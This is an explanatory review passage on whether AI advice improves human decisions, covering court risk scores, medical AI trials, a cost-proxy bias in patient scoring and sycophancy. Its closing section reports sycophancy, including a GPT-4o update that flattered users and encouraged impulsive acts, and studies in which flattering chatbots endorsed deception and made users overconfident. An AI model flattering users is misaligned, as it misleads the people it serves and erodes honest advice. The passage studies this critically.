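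Seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions, and following the score alone would have given worse results than leaving the decision to a judge. The second finding is less certain because it is subject to the selective-labels problem.

By contrast, 90% of judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. The two studies used different scores, judges and definitions of a mistake, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that a court has to test locally whether its algorithm is better than its judges and whether giving them the score helps.

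### Asking the person and the AI separately

If people are bad at judging advice, one solution is to have them decide without it. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Suppose that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

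0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.83

The combination is more accurate than either alone. But if people are right only 51% of the time, combined accuracy falls to 66%, below the AI's 80%, because the tiebreaker is close to guessing.

Berger and colleagues tried the method on their ten datasets by pairing judgements that people had already made without AI. It beat AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It worked because tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice.

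When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers judging independently rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. People and the AI often found the same cases difficult, so their errors were related. Applied to the 34 disagreements in the earlier table, the tiebreakers' average rates give about 21 correct answers, the same as the AI alone. On average, then, separate judgements recover what people lose by handling advice badly, but they do not clearly produce synergy. The method beat the AI in some datasets and only narrowed the gap in others.

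This method also needs more people. Depending on the dataset, a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital could improve the results by reserving its most experienced doctors for this role, but a poor tiebreaker can leave a good doctor with worse results than AI advice would. The evidence also comes from recombining answers people had already given, and people might take less care if they knew that their judgement was only one of two or three.

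The method did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, including one with expert dermatologists, who gained nothing from the explanations. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could detect only 51% of the time.

A formula can also combine the separate judgements of a person and a machine, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that Felipe Yáñez and colleagues found such a formula can beat both the person and the machine, even on tasks where the machine is better than the person.

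### Advice that shows when to trust it

Where a person must make the final decision, the AI can help by showing which of its answers are doubtful. To do this, it must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue about which answers to reject.

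Suppose a person answers 70% of each kind of question correctly and can consult one of two AI systems. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, and the person follows a system only when its confidence is above 70%.

| | Right on the easier half | Right on the harder half | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Second system | 95% | 55% | 75% | 82.5% |

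The second system is less accurate but more useful. The person follows it on the easier half and relies on her own judgement on the harder half, so together they get (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5% right. If she could only guess, she would do best to always follow whichever system she had, so the more accurate one would be more useful.

Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which colour was the most common. An AI assistant gave each of them an answer and a confidence score. People made better decisions when the assistant's confidence better predicted whether it was right, and a less accurate assistant could sometimes help more than a more accurate one. The experiment shows that people can use a good confidence signal, although judging coloured dots is very different from choosing a medical treatment.

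Current systems may not express confidence in a way that reliably separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Li and Steyvers found that LLMs differed widely in this ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, and that the more accurate models were not always the more sensitive. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which LLMs mostly said they were 80% to 100% confident whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better, but a buyer could not tell by comparing only their accuracy.

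The AI could also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin tested this in a simulated hiring task, described in Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind*. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions. Those who received recommendations only where people were likely to be unsure or wrong chose more accurately than those who had no help or used an ordinary predictive algorithm. To build such a tool, a company has to know where its recruiters go wrong. That is easy in a simulation, but a real employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

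## Whether AI advice improves care and patients' health

Medicine is a good place to test whether better answers lead to better results, because it has large randomised trials of AI advice and its outcomes can be checked. Unlike an employer that has turned an applicant away, a clinic can call its patients two weeks later and ask whether they got better. For advice to improve a patient's health, it has to be right, someone has to act on it, and the action has to change the course of the illness. Most studies measure only whether clinicians give better answers.

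### Written cases

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 German medical students descriptions of three patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. Half the students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as well as books and websites. These students named the right disease in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. ChatGPT's first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time, so students with ChatGPT did better than either alone. This is rare, although their lead over ChatGPT was only six answers out of 102 and could be luck.

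The effect of ChatGPT differed greatly between cases. In one, the patient had a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85% of the students with ChatGPT identified and none of the students without it did. In another, the patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. In the ChatGPT group, 73.5% of students had the right answer before they consulted it, and only 52.9% did afterwards. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood. Two students asked it about the age limit for that disease and kept their correct answer. The study used only three cases, so the overall result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

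Experienced doctors also diagnosed more accurately with AI advice in a trial on kidney disease. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. They counted a case as solved if the right diagnosis was among a doctor's top three. Doctors working alone solved 37.2% of the cases, and doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions solved 57.5%. GPT-5 alone solved 77.1%.

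The doctors missed more correct answers by ignoring good suggestions than by following bad ones. In 178 answers, the doctors were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but they corrected only 85 of these. A wrong suggestion led them to change a right answer to a wrong one only once. Before seeing any suggestions, the doctors in the AI group had solved 25.4% of cases, fewer than the doctors who never got help. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the difference may be due to chance. Either way, comparing the two groups gives a more cautious estimate of the benefit than comparing the same doctors before and after they saw the suggestions.

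The doctors without AI in this trial had no other reference material, whereas doctors in practice look things up. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an earlier trial in which both groups could use their usual references. Fifty doctors worked through six complex cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a more encouraging trial, in which two ways of working with AI raised doctors' accuracy from 75% to 82% and 85%, still below the AI's 90%.

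Prescribing is closer to treatment than diagnosis is. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted 91 prescribing problems in 40 written cases and asked six pharmacists to find them. The pharmacists found 61% with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% without it. But with so few pharmacists, the differences between pharmacists alone, the LLM alone and the two together were not statistically significant. The pharmacists noticed fewer of the wrong doses with the LLM (43%) than without it (52%). Recommended doses vary between countries and hospitals, and the researchers point out that the model had not been trained specifically on current dosing guidelines.

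Written cases probably make AI look better than it would be in practice, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. In a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, LLMs beat people in a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

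### Real patients' files

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues from Stanford and Google (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trial used the records of 107 real patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient's records, and one of them, chosen at random, could consult AMIE. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had access to AMIE.

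The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one made without it in 32.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. They also preferred the AMIE-assisted plans for treatment and further testing, but saw no clear difference in the diagnoses.

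AMIE also made mistakes. The cardiologists reported that it had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In another case, two scans gave different figures for how much blood the patient's heart pumped with each beat, and AMIE, which had no access to the scan dates, responded that one figure must be wrong. A cardiologist who checked the chart found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the scans.

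Specialists' approval is a reasonable measure of the quality of advice, but it has limits. The judges worked at the same clinic as the specialists who had helped to refine AMIE. They were different people, but the system may still have picked up that clinic's preferences. The researchers also did not use AMIE to treat anyone, so the trial can't show whether the patients would have lived longer under the plans that the specialists preferred.

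### Breast screening in Sweden

In MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI advice, researchers assigned 105,934 women in ordinary breast screening in Sweden to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also helped the radiologists read the scans. Screening with AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

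Sánchez gives the main results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

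Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase in cancers found at screening, but the result for interval cancers is less certain. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. It met that standard but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

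The rise in sensitivity does not settle the matter either. With AI, sensitivity was

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

If interval cancers had stayed at the standard group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, because radiologists found more cancers at screening. For every 100,000 women, they found about 140 more cancers with AI, while only about 21 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. But some might never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and those women would have had treatment they did not need.

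Some evidence suggests that the benefit is real. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, although the trial was not designed to test that difference. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody knows yet whether AI reading saves lives. Even if it doesn't, a screening programme that is short of radiologists gains a lot from needing 44% fewer readings without missing more cancers.

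### What radiologists chose to read with AI

A German study covered over four times as many women but did not assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) used data on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could decide whether to use AI on it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

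The software labelled some scans as clearly normal, and radiologists could see these labels before choosing which program to read a scan in. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI program and the rest in their usual software, partly because the AI program at first could not enlarge all four images of a scan at once. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans. The researchers called the resulting bias severe and had to change their analysis plan.

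They adjusted the results for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI had labelled it normal:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for more tests, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

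The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It may well be right, since other methods of adjustment gave similar results and the analysis found almost no effect in a sham comparison where AI could have had none. But readers have to trust that Eisemann and colleagues identified every important reason why a radiologist might choose AI for one scan and not another. In a trial like MASAI, random assignment keeps those reasons from biasing the comparison, even if nobody knows what they are.

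The German study is still valuable because its result is in the same direction as MASAI's, in a different country, with different software and 119 radiologists. It also gives more detail on overdiagnosis. AI use was associated with one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance.

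### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kenyan trial, which tested an LLM on almost all the problems that bring people to a clinic and then followed the patients. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial randomly assigned 103 of them, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which the officer could ignore.

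The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing whose officers had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency or hospital care, and harm or serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. When the clinical officer had AI, the odds that the panel considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds that it considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer.

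The better ratings may partly reflect better notes. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, which would make a visit look more thorough even if the treatment didn't change. The trial found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the LLM cost about 4 cents.

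### How 2.2% can be better than 2.0%

The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI when the trial's analysis compared similar clinics and officers (adjusted odds ratio 0.77), but the AI group did slightly worse in the raw figures. Both results can be correct if officers with AI saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. Similarly, in the earlier tutoring example, pupils with tutors failed more often overall even though tutoring helped them, because most of them were already struggling.

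Something like this probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not prove a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a slight increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

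### Harmful advice and ignored advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports what officers at the same clinics did with advice from an earlier version of the tool. For this audit, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which an officer had asked the LLM for a full consultation.

The doctors found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of these, some or all of the harmful advice ended up in the patient's record. In 118 visits (8.0%), officers changed their notes after seeing the LLM's advice in a way that removed a risk to the patient, completely in 67 visits and partly in 51.

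In one case, an officer had recorded only a child's cough and abdominal pain, although the child had been soiling for a long time. The LLM suggested that the child might be constipated, and the officer examined the child again and prescribed laxatives, a change of diet and a toilet routine. Some of the LLM's errors came from local habits and conditions. It read "FGC", the officers' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

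Officers appeared to follow 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the advice that could have removed a risk. The two figures are not quite comparable. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that the LLM had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer could follow that advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to remove a risk. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

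The audit also had no comparison group, so some officers might have corrected their notes without the LLM. It does show that officers made no changes in response to the LLM in 62% of visits. In 362 visits, they kept to a plan that the doctors considered potentially harmful, even though the LLM had given helpful advice.

### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

An earlier quality-improvement study of 40,000 visits at the same group of clinics reported that an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. The later trial's uncertain effect on patients is consistent with that finding. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, is an error, but the patient will usually recover anyway. Preventing such errors is worthwhile, although it may hardly change how many patients are still ill two weeks later.

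Several things can limit how much AI advice improves patients' health. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and better decisions at the clinic could prevent half of those failures. The other ten have causes the officer can't control, such as a patient being unable to afford the medicine or catching a new infection. If the AI gives the right advice in eight of the ten preventable cases and officers act on it in half of those, it prevents four failures, and the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.6%.

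That would be a useful gain for a tool that costs 4 cents a visit, but a trial of this size would probably not detect it. A trial would need over 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and even more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 in each, and its researchers expected AI to halve the failure rate. Deaths and hospital stays are rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

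Officers in the trial still left advice unused, even though the newer version checked the notes automatically. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. A newer model could improve on the 92%, but there is more to gain from getting officers to act on advice that is already good.

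Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. The clinics already ran regular audits and gave their staff feedback, so they had less room to improve than many public clinics. Officers with and without AI worked in the same buildings and could have learned from one another. 14 days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. These are good reasons to run a larger and longer trial, though it might find no effect.

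### Where the gains are firmest

The strongest evidence that AI improves clinicians' work comes from tasks in which it marks something specific on an image. Besides mammography, Sánchez describes two randomised trials of software that marks possible adenomas while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Adenomas are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In one trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, they found at least one in 29.1% with it and 20.3% without it. Many of the extra growths were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

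Sánchez suggests that these tasks suit AI because its advice is easy to check. If the software draws a box around a spot, the doctor can look at it. If an LLM proposes a rare disease, checking it may take as much thought as making the diagnosis. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the kidney trial, in which doctors rejected about half of the correct suggestions they needed. Screening also suits large trials, because programmes handle the same kind of image thousands of times and biopsies show whether suspicious findings were cancer.

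Wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, researchers supplied suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system and deliberately made some of them wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. In another experiment, ten British screening readers working unaided caught a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI system had missed, but only 39% when they used the system. Both experiments included far more AI errors than normal practice would, so they show that bad advice can mislead radiologists but don't measure how often it does.

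The German software reduces this danger by showing its warning only after a radiologist has judged a scan normal. In that study, radiologists found 204 cancers after such warnings. They also found 20 cancers that a fully automatic system would have missed, because the AI had labelled those scans normal.

A tool can fail even when its task is narrow. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't notice how poor the program's overall record was.

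Another audit examined a program that picked out patients who needed extra care. The program worked as designed, but it used past spending on a patient as a proxy for how ill the patient was. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. When the researchers replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

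## Whether AI advisers serve what people want and need

The American program that used spending as a proxy for illness forecast spending accurately but still sent help to the wrong people. An adviser can fail someone because it has the wrong goal, because it misunderstands her, or because she uses it badly. It helps to know which, because a more capable system is no use to a patient if its goal is something other than her health.

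### Predicting costs instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a patient-scoring algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a care-management programme, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

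The developers had left race out of the data. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Someone who checked only the forecasts' accuracy would have found almost nothing wrong.

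But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but made more emergency visits. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

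Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of care for a white patient and $2,000 for a Black patient. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score to a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. Among real patients at the score that qualified them automatically, white patients had 3.8 chronic illnesses on average and Black patients had 4.8.

The researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised Black patients' share of the automatic places to 46.5%. They also trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, to see what a different target would achieve.

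| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, but all three did reasonably well on the other measures. A developer could have defended choosing any of them, yet the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one as with another.

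Doctors had the final say over many of the places in the programme but corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem by repeating the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost, as Obermeyer and colleagues suggested, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing records, so it shows that the scores became fairer but not that anyone's health improved.

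The fault lay entirely in the goal, so a more powerful algorithm would have predicted costs better and kept the gap. More data could even have made matters worse, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. For example, people who live far from the nearest hospital get less treatment, so distance may help to predict a patient's costs. An algorithm that learns this will give patients who live far away lower scores, for a reason unrelated to how ill they are.

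### Targets since 2019

A later reanalysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), supports changing the target from cost to health. A model trained on health narrowed the gap between Black and white patients by about half a chronic illness compared with one trained on cost. The cost model also overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's, an error that a check on race alone would have missed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of only 1,024 patients was enough to find a distorted target.

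Cost nevertheless remains a common target for prediction. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, write that care-management programmes in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital use. Researchers also still build models to predict which patients will have high costs. De Ruijter, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management*, developed two for Dutch hospitals, and *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* proposes using Norwegian models to guide preventive care.

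These models may be less unfair than the American one, because spending may follow need more closely in countries where care is cheap for the patient. The Dutch researchers also favour combining the cost forecast with a clinical assessment of need. But in any country, people who avoid doctors cost little, even if they need care. The American results suggest that clinicians' assessments may not correct much if the score has already been used to choose which patients they see.

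Even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong target, because the sickest patients, like the pupils most likely to fail, don't always benefit most from extra help. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose care will be very expensive but who can't yet use a care coordinator. Someone who has just started taking insulin may cost less but benefit much more from one.

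A study compared two groups of clinics in Washington State, with 9,266 high-risk patients in total. One group kept ranking patients by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care. The other switched to ranking them by how much an algorithm predicted the programme would reduce that risk. After the switch, the second group had 92 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patient-months relative to the first (95% confidence interval 72 to 113).

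That is a large effect, but the clinics were not assigned at random, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, which runs the programme and is paid out of the savings. Staff reached only 31% of the patients. Visits among those patients fell by 208 per 1,000 patient-months, which accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore came from people the programme never reached, and other differences between the clinics may explain some of it.

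### When the public asks for medical advice

An LLM that can produce the right medical answer can still fail to help a patient find it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about illnesses that ranged from a cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

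The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
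|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No clear difference from people with a model |

The 48% is calculated from the study's finding that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the group with LLMs. People who consulted a model did worse at naming the condition than people who mostly searched the web, and no better at deciding where to go for help. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

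The transcripts show that some of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation, and more was lost before participants gave their final answers. When given a whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one only about 69% of the time, and fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one.

Part of the first drop came from people leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest other causes.

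The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave too much weight to an unimportant detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second drop came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

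Here the goal was sound, and the failure came partly from how well the models understood people and partly from how people used the models. It would be harsh to blame the users for much of it, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Doctors ask questions for this reason, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot will need the same skill. Some participants, however, did steer a conversation away from a model's mistake.

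The usual tests would not have revealed any of this. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. When an LLM played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

The study has limits that could make chatbots look more or less helpful than they are. The participants were not ill, so they were not frightened or in pain, and they could not notice a new symptom when a chatbot asked about it. They used models from 2024, and a current LLM may be better at asking for missing information. Clinicians with an LLM often do better than clinicians without one, as in the kidney trial, but they already know what to tell it and can recognise a sensible answer.

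### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers can cause it unintentionally. They improve a chatbot by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If users' approval counts towards the score, and users approve of answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree.

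Suppose that users are mistaken in 30% of their questions, and that they give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of those that correct them. A chatbot that always agrees will get a thumbs-up 80% of the time. An honest one, which corrects users whenever they are wrong, will get

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

Training on approval alone therefore favours the flatterer. If the developers also score accuracy, the honest chatbot gets 100% for it and the flatterer 70%. The honest one then has the higher total score unless approval makes up more than five-sixths of the total.

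OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, made it flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

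The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't verify it without the training data. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

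OpenAI's checks before the launch had the same weakness as the training. The model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Experiments suggest that flattery affects people's judgement as well as their mood. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a conflict in their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced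 that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief political conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as biased.

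A sycophantic chatbot agrees with a user whether or not she is right, so its agreement gives her no reason to become more certain, even if she was right all along. If its agreement does make her more certain, she has counted her own opinion twice, as in correlation neglect. Both studies measured opinions and intentions after short conversations, and neither shows how months of such advice affect a friendship.

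The goal is again at fault, because developers used approval as a proxy for helpfulness. Users make the problem worse by rewarding the flattery that misleads them. A company that judges its chatbot by how often people return will rate the more flattering version as more successful.

### Acting beyond what anyone asked

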